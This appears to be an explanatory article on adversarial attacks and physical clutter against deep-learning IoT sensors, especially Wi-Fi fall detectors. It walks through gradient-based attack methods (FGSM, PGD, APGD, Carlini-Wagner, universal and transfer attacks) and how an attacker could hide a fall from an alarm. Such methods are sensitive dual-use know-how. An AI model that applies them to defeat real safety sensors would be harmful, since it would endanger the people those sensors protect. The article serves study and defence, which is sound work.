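# Adversarial Examples and Physical Clutter in Deep Learning for IoT Sensing

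## From physical event to model output: how IoT sensing works and where it can go wrong

Internet of Things (IoT) sensing means inferring physical events or states from data collected by connected devices. A router, a ceiling radar module, a doorbell camera or a wristband records a signal, and software turns it into a statement such as "someone fell" or "three people are in the room". Increasingly, the software is a deep neural network, a model with many layers of arithmetic. Engineers fit its settings to recorded examples instead of writing rules by hand.

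These models fail in two ways that can look identical from the model's output. An attacker can supply an adversarial example, which is an input altered on purpose, usually slightly, to make the model give a wrong answer. The change is called the perturbation. The model can also err without an attacker because of clutter, meaning objects, reflections and background signals that reach the sensor but are not its target. Examples include a sofa in a room with a Wi-Fi fall detector and a refrigerator's hum picked up by a microphone.

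### From a fall to an array of numbers

Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Cross-Domain WiFi Fall Detection via Physics-Driven Attention-Enhanced Transformers*, built a fall detector, intended for older people living alone, from two computers with ordinary Wi-Fi cards. One computer broadcasts 1,000 packets a second and the other receives them. The system uses no camera, and the person wears no sensor.

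In a fall, the person typically loses balance, drops for roughly 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, hits the floor and then lies still. Meanwhile, radio waves from the first computer reach the receiver both directly and by reflecting off the walls, the furniture and the person's body. This arrival of one signal over several routes is called multipath. The routes off the walls stay the same length throughout the fall, while those off the body change length from one packet to the next.

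Wi-Fi divides its channel into many narrow frequencies, or subcarriers, and every packet contains pilot symbols, a pattern the receiver knows in advance. By comparing the pattern that arrived with the pattern that left, the receiver estimates how the surroundings changed the strength and phase of each subcarrier (phase is the position of the wave within its cycle). That estimate is the channel state information, or CSI. An older measure, received signal strength, gives one overall power level and so loses most of this detail. Han, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation*, write the CSI at frequency f as a sum over the N routes:

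H(f) = Σ αᵢ · e^(−j2πfτᵢ), for i = 1 to N

Here αᵢ is the wave's remaining strength after route i, τᵢ is its travel time, and the exponential converts travel time into phase. Walls and furniture contribute a steady part of the sum, and the body contributes a changing part. The receiver measures only the total, in which waves from different routes reinforce or cancel one another. At 5 GHz a wavelength is about 6 centimetres, so a body that moves a few centimetres can shift the phase of its reflection by a full cycle. This sensitivity lets the method detect small movements, but it also lets everything else in the room affect the measurement.

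CSI values are complex numbers, and the detector keeps only their amplitude, the square root of the sum of the squared real and imaginary parts. *STAR*, another Wi-Fi activity recognition system, does the same because noise and hardware distortion affect amplitude less than phase. With three receiving antennas and 30 subcarriers each, Wang and colleagues get 90 amplitudes per packet, or 450,000 in a five-second window. A low-pass filter removes fast fluctuations, and down-sampling by a factor of eight leaves 625 time steps, or 56,250 values.

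The software then normalizes each window by subtracting its smallest value and dividing by its range, so that every window runs from 0 to 1. Wang and colleagues do this window by window because absolute amplitude depends heavily on the size of the room, the distance between the devices and the furniture. Amritha, Rahman and colleagues (2026), who use two low-cost ESP32 boards in *A Proof-of-Concept Study of Wi-Fi Channel State Information-Based Fall Detection*, instead subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation. Both methods cancel a change that multiplies every amplitude by the same factor, but they can't cancel the effect of furniture, which strengthens some signal routes and blocks others.

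### From the array to an alarm

The first stage of Wang and colleagues' network measures how much each subcarrier fluctuates over 15 consecutive time steps, about an eighth of a second, and reduces the weight of regions that fluctuate little. Convolutional layers then slide small filters across the array to pick out local patterns. Next, a transformer, which relates distant parts of a sequence, connects the loss of balance to the stillness several seconds later. This connection matters because sitting down fast briefly resembles a fall. The network outputs a probability that the window contains a fall.

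The live system evaluates a new window every half second, so consecutive windows overlap by four and a half seconds. If the predicted probability of a fall passes a threshold, for instance 50%, the status changes from "Normal" to "Wait", and it changes to "Alert" only after an unbroken run of high probabilities. This rule suppresses false alarms from a single odd window, but it also means that a real fall must produce a high probability several times in a row to trigger an alert.

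### A standard for the measurement: IEEE 802.11bf

Earlier Wi-Fi standards did not explicitly support sensing. According to *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (Gopalakrishnan and Hailes, 2025), the first widely used tool for reading CSI from an Intel card needed modified drivers. IEEE 802.11bf, an amendment to the Wi-Fi standard, adds this support. The IEEE 802.11 Working Group gives its publication date as 26 September 2025, and the IEEE catalogue (2025) lists it as active, for licence-exempt bands between 1 and 7.125 GHz and above 45 GHz.

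The amendment sets out how devices arrange a measurement. According to *Wi-Fi* (2025), they first discover each other and establish security, then agree on roles and a schedule, take the measurements, and close the session. *Temporal vs Spectral Resolution in CSI Reporting for Wi-Fi ISAC* (Zakeri, Roy and colleagues, 2026) examines a variant in which an access point sends a packet with no data in it, and another device measures the CSI and reports back. One report takes between 44 and 64,624 bytes, and reports compete with ordinary traffic for airtime. The standard therefore allows the device to first send a short value for how much the channel has changed, and the access point requests the full report only if that value reaches a threshold. Manufacturers decide how to compute the value. If someone falls and the value stays below the threshold, the model would never receive the measurements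 of that fall.

This procedure does not specify how software recognizes a fall. SMARTmania's *Revoluce v chytré domácnosti* points out that the standard does not bring a common application or equal accuracy across manufacturers. A Wi-Fi 6 or Wi-Fi 7 label does not mean a device supports the standard. Zakeri and colleagues expect Wi-Fi 8 devices to support it.

Commercial motion detection predates the standard. *Integrated Sensing and Communication* (2025) describes one deployment on more than 10 million Wi-Fi routers. In August 2026, the American internet provider Comcast offered opt-in motion detection to existing customers with its advanced routers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). These products detect movement, which is much easier than distinguishing a fall from a quick sit-down.

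### What other sensors deliver

Millimetre-wave radar sends its own signal, usually a chirp whose frequency rises steadily. When an echo returns, the radar is already transmitting at a higher frequency. The difference between the two frequencies is 2dS/c, where d is the distance to the object, S is the rate at which the chirp's frequency rises and c is the speed of light. If the frequency rises by 30 MHz per microsecond, a person three metres away produces a difference of 600 kHz. Han and colleagues describe how processing across successive chirps gives speed, and processing across antennas gives angle. A model may receive these measurements as maps or as a point cloud, which is a set of detected positions in three-dimensional space.

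Motion sensors worn on the body measure acceleration and rotation along three axes, many times a second. They measure the person directly, so the room's layout has little effect on the data, but Wang and colleagues note that older users forget to wear or charge them. Microphones record air pressure over time, which software often converts into a spectrogram, a picture of how much energy each frequency carries at each moment. Vibration sensors fixed to a floor or a machine similarly record movement in the solid over time, including vibrations from footsteps and falls. Cameras record grids of brightness and colour values. They capture far more detail than the other sensors, but they intrude more on privacy and need light and an unobstructed view.

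Although these sensors differ, they all give the model an array of numbers, and the model has no other access to the room.

### Model, training, loss and gradient

A model in this sense is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Wang and colleagues' network has about 10.5 million of them. Training means searching for parameter values that give good answers on labelled examples, in this case windows that people have marked "fall" or "no fall".

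To search, the training program needs a score for how wrong an answer is, called the loss. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. If a window contains a fall, the loss is about 0.1 when the model gives "fall" a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3, or 22 times as much, when it gives a probability of 0.1. Wang and colleagues multiply this loss by the square of the probability that the model gave to the wrong label, which raises the ratio to about 1,770. They also add a factor of three to penalize missed falls. Training then concentrates on hard cases, such as weak signals from behind an obstacle.

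The gradient gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The program moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this over many batches of examples. Gradient-based attacks use the same calculus but hold the parameters fixed and vary the input.

The loss covers only the training examples, so training favors any pattern that separates falls from other activities in those examples, including patterns specific to the room. Wang and colleagues argue that a model trained in one room learns that room's multipath in this way and can then miss falls in a differently built bedroom or corridor. This problem is called domain shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Wi-Fi Sensing Generalizability*, attribute domain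 shift in Wi-Fi sensing to differences in devices, bodies and surroundings. The fall detector faces domain shift even if the room stays the same, because its training data come from 22 volunteers aged 24 to 43 who fell on purpose, while its intended users are elderly people who fall by accident.

### Three ways to miss the same fall

Suppose an elderly man falls in his living room and no alarm sounds.

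An intruder on the computer that runs the detector could rewrite the window of data just before it enters the neural network. The intruder can set each of the 56,250 numbers independently, to any value and with perfect timing, because no radio wave has to produce them. Researchers often run this attack on recorded datasets, since it needs no radio equipment and anyone can repeat it exactly. It shows how fragile the model is, but it is a less convincing threat to a real home because a person with that much control could probably switch the alarm off.

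In a physical attack, somebody changes the signal in the room, and so what the sensor measures, without touching the software or the stored data. A transmitter behind the wall might add a signal, or a panel might alter the reflections. The attacker's wave reaches the receiver over its own set of routes, then passes through channel estimation, filtering and normalization before it affects the network. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes stress that a perturbation sent by radio may therefore arrive in a quite different form from the one intended. The attacker also doesn't know when the man will fall. But the attacker needs no password. The security that 802.11bf devices establish at the start of a session can protect a report on its way to the access point, but it cannot help when the receiver has accurately measured a manipulated channel.

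In the last version, the man's daughter had moved the sofa the previous weekend. The sofa adds steady reflections, which the network's first stage can largely suppress. If it now stands between the spot where he fell and the receiver, it also weakens the part of the signal produced by his movement and smooths out its sharpest changes, so the fall starts to resemble a gentler movement. No one chose the sofa's position to mislead the network, so there is no reason to expect the worst possible effect. But it can affect every fall in that corner for as long as the sofa stays there.

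Research has tended to treat these failures separately. The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, excludes failures without an adversary. The distinction makes no difference to the man on the floor, but it matters to an engineer because a defence against edited data may not help when a sofa hides the fall. In some cases, only intent separates the last two versions. A person who works out where a sofa would hide a fall, and puts it there for that reason, is carrying out a physical attack.

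### What an attacker knows and wants

NIST classifies attacks partly by what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the target model's structure and parameters, and NIST's definition also includes knowledge of the training data. Few real attackers know this much, and researchers study white-box attacks mainly to test systems against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see inside the model. Some black-box attackers can submit inputs and observe the outputs. Others use a transfer attack, in which they train a substitute model, compute a perturbation on it, and apply that perturbation to the target.

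NIST calls the range between the two gray-box, and many sensing products may belong there. Wang and colleagues, for instance, built their detector around EfficientNet-B0, a published image-recognition network, and started training from parameters fitted to a public collection of photographs. Readers of their paper know the model's structure and where its training began, but not its final parameters.

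Attackers also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular one. The targeted goal is stricter when a model chooses among walking, sitting, waving and falling. When a model has only two possible answers, the goals are the same, because the only wrong answer for a fall is "no fall".

The alarm rule makes hiding a fall easier than raising a false alarm. The attacker has to push consecutive windows over the threshold until the run is long enough to raise a false alarm, but can hide a fall by lowering the scores of a few well-placed windows so that no run of high scores reaches the required length.

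## How adversarial perturbations are computed and why small ones can work

Computing an adversarial perturbation is an optimization problem: find a change to the input that makes the model wrong, and keep the change within a size limit. Write x for the clean input, y for its correct label, f for the model and δ for the perturbation. The attacker looks for a δ that satisfies

f(x + δ) ≠ y and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

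Here ε is the budget, and the double bars stand for a norm, a single number that measures the size of δ. The L0 norm counts how many values changed, the L∞ norm is the largest change to any one value, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Changing each of 14,000 values by 0.01 gives an L2 norm of about 1.2. Changing only one value by 1.2 gives the same L2 norm, but an L∞ norm about 120 times as large.

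Attackers find δ by following the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which leads towards inputs that the model gets wrong. They cannot try every possible δ, because even with two choices per value, a window of 14,000 values allows 2^14,000 different changes.

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013) first documented the effect systematically in image classifiers. Szegedy and colleagues used a general-purpose optimizer to search for an image close to the original that the classifier would mislabel. This worked but took a lot of computation for each image.

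### One step, and the linear case

A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

J is the loss, θ stands for the model's parameters, and ∇ₓJ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient component, so every input value moves by exactly ε in whichever direction raises the loss. A step about as small as an 8-bit image can store changed how GoogLeNet, an image classifier, classified a photograph.

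Small changes can matter because their effects add up across many inputs. Suppose a fall detector multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results into a score. Its input has 14,000 values, covering 56 frequencies and 250 time steps, the shape of the windows in one collection of Wi-Fi recordings that Gopalakrishnan and Hailes attack. Every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and the attacker may change each value by 0.01. The attacker lowers the inputs with positive weights and raises those with negative weights. Each change reduces the score by 0.0001, and together they reduce it by 1.4. If the detector converts scores to probabilities with the usual logistic formula, that is enough to lower the probability of a fall from 80% to just under 50%.

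If a coin toss instead decides the direction of each change, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical net effect is 0.0001 times the square root of 14,000, or about 0.012. The probability moves from 80% to roughly 79.8% or 80.2%. Aligning the changes with the weights makes them 118 times as effective as random changes of the same size, and this advantage grows with the square root of the number of inputs.

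A detector that passes a random-noise test may therefore still be easy to attack. Nearly all random directions barely change the score, but an attacker needs only one harmful direction and can calculate it. Running more trials doesn't help much, because a random draw as harmful as the aligned change would lie 118 standard deviations from the average.

Experiments on handwritten digits show the same gap. Szegedy and colleagues found that a classifier still got 51% of images right after they added random noise with a standard deviation of 1, but got none right after adversarial changes of about 0.06. Training on random noise doesn't give much protection either. Goodfellow and colleagues found that a network misclassified 89.4% of their adversarial digits after ordinary training, and 86.2% or 90.4% after training with two kinds of random noise of the same maximum size as the adversarial changes.

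Noise tests are still useful for measuring tolerance of a receiver's electronic noise, but they are a poor substitute for tests with clutter. The cancellation in the coin-toss calculation depends on independent changes, and a sofa or a wall changes many frequencies and time steps together.

### Many steps: PGD and APGD

For a purely linear model, the one-step method finds the worst possible perturbation within an L∞ budget. A deep network is only roughly linear, and its gradient changes as the input moves. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient at each one:

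xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₜ, y)))

Here α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which brings the input back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. With an L∞ budget, the projection clips each value separately. With an L2 budget, the attack normally steps along the gradient itself instead of its sign, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation to length ε.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the standard test. Because PGD might stop at a poor local maximum and miss a much more damaging perturbation elsewhere, they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended far apart, with nearly perpendicular perturbations, but at very similar losses. They conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better. They also used the search during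 training, which is the basis of adversarial training.

PGD can still miss adversarial perturbations. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many failures to a badly chosen step size. Their variant, APGD, adjusts the step size automatically, starting at twice the perturbation budget and reducing it only when progress stalls. Each update combines three quarters of the new move with one quarter of the previous one, which keeps the search moving past small bumps in the loss surface.

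In a run of 100 steps, APGD checks its progress at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss. It also halves the step size if the best loss has not improved since the last check and that check did not change the step size. After each halving, the search returns to the best point it has found. The user has to choose only the number of steps.

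With the ordinary loss, APGD beat the best of six PGD settings on 32 of 43 models. The average improvement over the best single PGD setting was less than one percentage point, so APGD mainly protects against a bad choice of settings.

The loss can also make a model seem more robust than it is. When a model gives the correct label a probability extremely close to 1, the gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, leaving PGD no direction to follow. Multiplying all the model's raw scores, called logits, by a large constant can cause this without changing any of its answers. Croce and Hein found one published defence whose gradients were almost all zero, and dividing its logits by a constant made the attack much more effective.

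Their alternative loss divides the gap between the correct label's logit and the highest logit among the wrong labels by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits overall, so rescaling the logits does not change the loss. The formula needs at least three classes, so a detector that chooses only between "fall" and "no fall" needs a different loss.

### The smallest change that works

PGD fixes the budget and makes the loss as large as it can. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, instead looked for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen label t. In its L2 version, their attack minimizes

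‖δ‖² + c · g(x + δ), where g(x′) = max(maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ)

Zᵢ is the logit for label i. When κ is zero, g is positive until t has the highest logit and zero after that, so raising t's logit further does not reduce g. With a positive κ, the optimizer continues until t's logit leads by κ. The constant c balances the two terms. If c is too small, the optimizer barely changes the clean input, and if it is too large, the optimizer moves quickly to label t but makes unnecessary changes along the way. Carlini and Wagner search for a suitable c over 20 rounds. They also write each input value as a function whose output always stays within the permitted range, which avoids clipping.

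The formulation of the objective affected the attack considerably. The best and worst of the seven versions of g differed by a factor of three in the quality of the result. The attack also succeeded on every image against defensive distillation, a defence that had reduced the success of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. A low success rate can therefore be due to a weak attack as well as a robust model.

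### Choosing the wrong answer

An attacker can also use the gradient methods to push the model toward a chosen label t. The attacker lowers the loss for t instead of raising the loss for the correct label, so the one-step formula becomes δ = −ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, t)).

Some wrong labels are much easier to produce than others, so Carlini and Wagner report results separately for the easiest label, the hardest and a random one. For models that identify people from Wi-Fi signals, Gopalakrishnan and Hailes run a targeted version of APGD that tries up to five wrong identities, starting with those the model already ranks as most likely. This is a reasonable way to search for weaknesses, but it is easier than the task of an intruder who has to pass as one particular resident.

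### One perturbation for many inputs

The methods so far need the input before they can compute its perturbation. An attacker who wants to hide a fall does not have the recording yet. A universal perturbation, written v, avoids this problem because it is the same for every input. It has to satisfy

‖v‖ ≤ ε and P(f(x + v) ≠ f(x)) ≥ 1 − ρ

where P is the probability over typical inputs and ρ is the share of inputs on which the attacker accepts failure.

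In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues built the perturbation v from a sample of images. They started with v at zero and went through the images one at a time. Whenever adding v did not change the model's answer, they calculated the smallest extra change that would, added it to v and projected the result back within the size limit. They repeated the whole pass until v changed the model's answer on enough of the sample.

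The team tested the perturbation on 50,000 images they had not used to compute it, and it changed between 78% and 94% of the answers, depending on the network. The changed answers clustered on a few labels, which the team suspected occupy large regions of the space of possible images. The percentages include changes to answers that were already wrong.

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes use a more direct method for Wi-Fi data. They repeatedly take a small batch of windows, calculate the gradient of the average loss and move v along it, with a budget tied to the average norm of the dataset. The attacker doesn't need to know the input, but timing still matters. If a five-second pattern starts half a second late, it no longer lines up with the time steps it was computed for, so an attacker on a live system would also have to make the pattern tolerate delays.

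### Attacking through a substitute

All of these calculations need gradients, which a black-box attacker cannot get from the target. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) showed how to attack using only the labels the target returns. They collected a small starting set, for instance ten images of each digit, had the target label it, and trained a substitute network on those labels. They then made new images by moving each existing one in the direction that changed the substitute's output fastest, had the target label these too, and trained the substitute again. After several rounds, the substitute's boundaries between classes were similar to the target's. When they computed adversarial images on the substitute, a remote classifier run by the company MetaMind misclassified 84% of them.

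The substitute and target can even be different kinds of model. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, reported transfer involving decision trees and support vector machines, older methods that do not use deep networks. With 800 queries to each system, they got misclassification rates of 96% on an Amazon system and 89% on a Google one. The margin κ in Carlini and Wagner's objective helps examples transfer, because an example that only just crosses the substitute's boundary may not cross the target's.

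Those services accepted any image the researchers uploaded. A fall detector takes its input from a receiver, so an attacker would have to act out each query in a room. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes instead train the substitute and the target on the same recordings. This allows a clean comparison between models, but it gives the attacker data that few real attackers would have.

### Why models have these weaknesses

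Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples exist because deep networks are too linear, so many tiny effects add up as they do in the worked example. Many researchers had at first suspected nearly the opposite, that the networks were too irregular and had fitted their training data too closely. Much of the evidence supports the linear explanation. Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step attack assumes linearity, and it works on many kinds of network. It also works on models that really are linear, and it raised a simple classifier's error in separating the digits 3 and 7 from 1.6% to 99%. Carlini and Wagner later found that the target's logit rose almost linearly along the straight line from a clean image to its adversarial version, with a correlation above 0.9.

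The linear explanation is incomplete. Mądry and colleagues found successful perturbations that pointed partly against the gradient at the clean image, and perturbations aligned less with that gradient as the allowed perturbation size grew.

Linearity alone also doesn't make a model fragile. In the worked example, if a real fall produced a signal of size 1 at every input, with the same signs as the weights, the score would be 140 and the attacker's change of 1.4 would hardly matter. The small perturbation succeeds because it matches the weights far better than natural signals do, and a full explanation has to account for that difference.

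One explanation for why small perturbations can work is that training rewards a model for using any pattern in the data that predicts the label, including patterns that a small change to the input can reverse. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* and other recent work trace this idea of predictive but "non-robust" features to research from 2019.

 

The weights of the classifier for 3s and 7s, for example, predicted the digit very well, yet Goodfellow and colleagues noted that a person looking at the pattern of their signs would not recognize anything to do with a 3 or a 7. Shared fragile patterns would also help explain why adversarial examples transfer between models, since two models trained on similar data can learn the same patterns. For Wi-Fi sensing, this account suggests a link between attacks and clutter, because one room's multipath is a pattern of this kind,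 and either an attacker or a piece of furniture could disturb it.

Another explanation is the high dimension of the input itself. If inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in 14,000 dimensions, and a model splits the sphere into equal halves with a flat cut through the centre, the typical distance from an input to the cut is the radius divided by the square root of 14,000, or about 0.8% of the radius, and 95% of inputs lie within 1.7%. No other boundary that splits the sphere equally leaves fewer points nearby. Results of this type are called isoperimetric inequalities, and *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) applies them to networks with random parameters. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) continues this line of theory.

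If random networks have adversarial examples, fragile patterns in the training data cannot be the only cause. But real sensor data do not spread evenly over a sphere. Readings at neighbouring Wi-Fi frequencies and time steps rise and fall together, so real windows occupy a much smaller set. The calculation for the sphere does not show how close these windows are to a trained model's boundary.

A network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions if it lets their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. The overlap causes interference, so activating one concept also partly activates others. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In small models, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and training for robustness changed the amount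 of superposition.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested the mechanism on an artificial task in which they could calculate the correct label after any perturbation. They forced a small linear network to represent its classes in a layer with fewer dimensions than classes, so the representations overlapped. The perturbations PGD found closely matched those they had predicted from the overlaps. Only 5% of attacks transferred between separately trained networks when the training data left the arrangement of the classes free, because each network arranged them differently. The share rose to 98% when correlations in the data forced nearly the same arrangement each time.

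When there were as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Any change large enough to alter the network's answer also altered the correct answer. The network was still linear, so this result supports the point that a linear model is safe when its weights match the true rule.

The evidence from real images is less clear. In an image classifier with ten classes and a two-dimensional layer, the overlaps predicted an attack's side effects on the other classes with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16. The stronger result came from a poor classifier, which labelled only 59% of clean images correctly, compared with 89% for the ten-dimensional network. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. Their experiments mostly concern the final layer, where a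 fall detector with two classes has little need for superposition, although overlaps could still arise in earlier layers.

These accounts overlap but imply different fixes. If fragile patterns are the cause, better data or training that discourages such patterns should help. Stevinson and colleagues argue instead that the same pattern can be robust or fragile depending on how the network stores it. The high-dimension account is the most pessimistic because it suggests that some weakness may survive any training method. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists other possible causes, including networks whose outputs change too fast with their inputs. Gorton and Lewis see no consensus on the basic mechanism, and later results have not produced one.

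### How small is small?

Research on radio sensing usually states the budget as an energy ratio in decibels. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes define the perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) as

PSR = 10 · log₁₀(‖δ‖² / ‖x‖²)

with L2 norms. Energy is the square of the norm, so the ratio of the norms themselves is 10 to the power of PSR/20. They test perturbations 40, 20, 10 and 5 dB below the signal. The last column below applies these budgets to the linear detector, with its inputs scaled to a standard deviation of 1.

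| Perturbation relative to signal | Share of the signal's energy | Share of the signal's norm | Largest shift in the linear detector's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 dB | 0.01% | 1% | 1.4 |
| −20 dB | 1% | 10% | 14 |
| −10 dB | 10% | 32% | 44 |
| −5 dB | 32% | 56% | 79 |

Only the first of these budgets is small in the everyday sense. At 10 dB below the signal, the perturbation's norm is almost a third of the signal's, and at 5 dB it is more than half. For comparison, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues allowed their universal perturbation an L2 norm of 2,000 against about 50,000 for an average image, which is 4%, or 28 dB below the signal. According to the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), even that is often slightly visible, which is why the team called it "quasi-imperceptible".

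The comparison between images and Wi-Fi is only rough, because the ratio depends on what counts as the signal. An image's norm includes its average brightness. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes subtract each frequency's average amplitude before the attack, so their signal is only the variation around that average. If a frequency has an average amplitude of 20 units and typically varies by 2, a perturbation with 32% of the variation's norm changes the amplitude by about 0.6 units. That is only 3% of the amplitude the receiver measured, but it is large compared with the changes caused by the movement that the model has to recognize.

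An L2 budget also doesn't limit how much any single value can change. At −20 dB, the attacker could change all 14,000 inputs by 0.1 standard deviations each, or change only one input by about 12 standard deviations. Both attacks have the same PSR, but a simple check for extreme values would catch the second.

Showing a person both versions of a photograph tests whether a perturbation is imperceptible. Carlini and Wagner caution that even for photographs, no norm measures human perception perfectly. People don't normally look at channel state information, and few could tell from a plot whether someone had altered it. A perturbation could escape notice because an automatic check accepts it, because the Wi-Fi connection keeps working, or because nobody in the room sees the transmitter, but a small norm doesn't guarantee any of these.

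Gopalakrishnan and Hailes judge perturbations by physical plausibility instead of human perception. In some of their attacks, the projection step also makes the perturbation resemble the changes that a real indoor channel produces. It spreads the perturbation across neighbouring frequencies, smooths it over time, matches it to the correlations between receiving antennas, and then reduces its total energy to the permitted PSR if necessary. This rules out changes that flip abruptly from one frequency to the next, which an intruder editing stored data could make but a radio wave in a room could hardly produce. A transmitter may still be unable to create the remaining perturbations, and Gopalakrishnan and Hailes describe their constraints as a proxy for an over-the-air attack.

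## Attacks on recorded sensor data: what the experiments measured

According to Han and colleagues, most experiments on adversarial attacks against radio-based activity recognition use recorded data. The success rates measure how sensitive a model is to changes in its input, but they don't show whether anyone could produce those changes in a room.

### Five models and four sets of Wi-Fi recordings

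Gopalakrishnan and Hailes made the most systematic comparison for Wi-Fi, attacking five kinds of neural network on four datasets. Two, both called NTU-Fi, come from a controlled laboratory. One holds 1,200 windows of six activities, and the other holds 840 windows of 14 people whom the model has to tell apart. The other two datasets belong to CSI-Bench, a collection recorded with commercial smart-home devices in everyday buildings. One holds 22,636 windows of five activities, and the other holds 11,485 windows of five people.

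The networks process a window in different ways. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) takes all the values as one long list. LeNet is a small convolutional network, and ResNet18 is a much deeper one. BiLSTM processes the time steps in order, both forwards and backwards. TimeSformer is a transformer that handles relations across time separately from relations within each moment. On unmodified windows, the networks' F1 scores, which penalize both missed and false detections, ranged from 93% to 99% for activity recognition on NTU-Fi and from 77% to 95% on CSI-Bench. For identification, they were at least 97% in every case. The test windows came from the same collections as the training windows, so we can infer little from these scores about performance in a new room.

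The attacker changes the data after the software has extracted the CSI and before the network receives it. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes chose this point because a receiver's automatic gain control and synchronization have no usable gradients, so an attacker cannot optimize through them. They describe the results as an upper bound on what an attacker could do. That is true only if the search found the most damaging perturbation available, and some of their results suggest that it did not.

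The table gives average success rates in percent. Each white-box figure averages results from five networks, with half of the runs subject to the radio constraints described below. The transfer figures are averaged in the same way over pairs of networks.

| Perturbation relative to signal | White-box, activities (NTU-Fi / CSI-Bench) | White-box, identification (NTU-Fi / CSI-Bench) | Transfer, activities (NTU-Fi / CSI-Bench) |
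|---|---|---|---|
| −40 dB | 3.0 / 13.2 | 0.4 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.2 |
| −20 dB | 34.5 / 47.7 | 1.0 / 0.2 | 2.1 / 3.6 |
| −10 dB | 58.9 / 59.2 | 11.4 / 1.4 | 7.7 / 13.0 |
| −5 dB | 64.8 / 69.4 | 17.6 / 13.4 | 14.5 / 22.1 |

Individual results vary widely around the averages. For CSI-Bench activities at −20 dB, the average is 47.7% and the standard deviation is 46.4 percentage points, close to the maximum possible for percentages with that average. Most runs must have ended near 0% or near 100%, so the average is a poor predictor of how a particular detector would perform.

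Transfer attacks were weak, even though the substitute and target models were trained on the same recordings, which should help the attacker. Even at −5 dB, where the perturbation has more than half the signal's norm, they succeeded on 14.5% and 22.1% of activity windows. Their average success rate for identification never exceeded 1.7%.

Universal perturbations did much better. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes tested them only at −10 dB, where one fixed pattern succeeded on 44.7% of the NTU-Fi activity windows and 46.4% of the CSI-Bench ones. They class this as a black-box attack, but their method uses a model's gradients over batches of recordings, and they describe no substitute model for this step. The attacker therefore seems to need access to the target model, but not to the window under attack.

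### Which model is the most robust?

The MLP resisted white-box attacks best, with average attack success rates of 4.2% on NTU-Fi activities and 29.0% on CSI-Bench activities. The most vulnerable models were TimeSformer on NTU-Fi (60.6%) and ResNet18 on CSI-Bench (63.0%). Gopalakrishnan and Hailes conclude that simple architectures resist attacks better than high-capacity ones. "Simple" must refer to structure rather than parameter count, because the MLP has 11 to 96 million parameters, depending on the dataset, while LeNet has at most 3.3 million.

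The MLP may also be less robust than it looks. On NTU-Fi activities, white-box attacks on it succeeded 4.2% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of only 2.6 points, yet universal perturbations at −10 dB succeeded 34.3% of the time. An attacker who can tailor the perturbation to each window could also use the universal one, so the tailored attack should succeed at least as often. Part of the discrepancy may come from the budget, since a universal perturbation sized for the average window is relatively large on a quiet one. But a gap this wide suggests that the white-box search got stuck, perhaps because of the vanishing gradients that Croce and Hein found in some published defences. If so, the white-box results show that the MLP is hard to attack with this particular search, but not that it is robust.

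### Why activities were easier to attack than identities

At −10 dB, white-box attacks succeeded on 59% of activity windows in both collections, but on 11% of identification windows in NTU-Fi and 1% in CSI-Bench. Part of this gap comes from the type of attack, because targeted attacks are harder than untargeted ones. The activity attacks were untargeted, to represent an attacker who wants to make the system useless, while the identification attacks were targeted, to represent an impostor.

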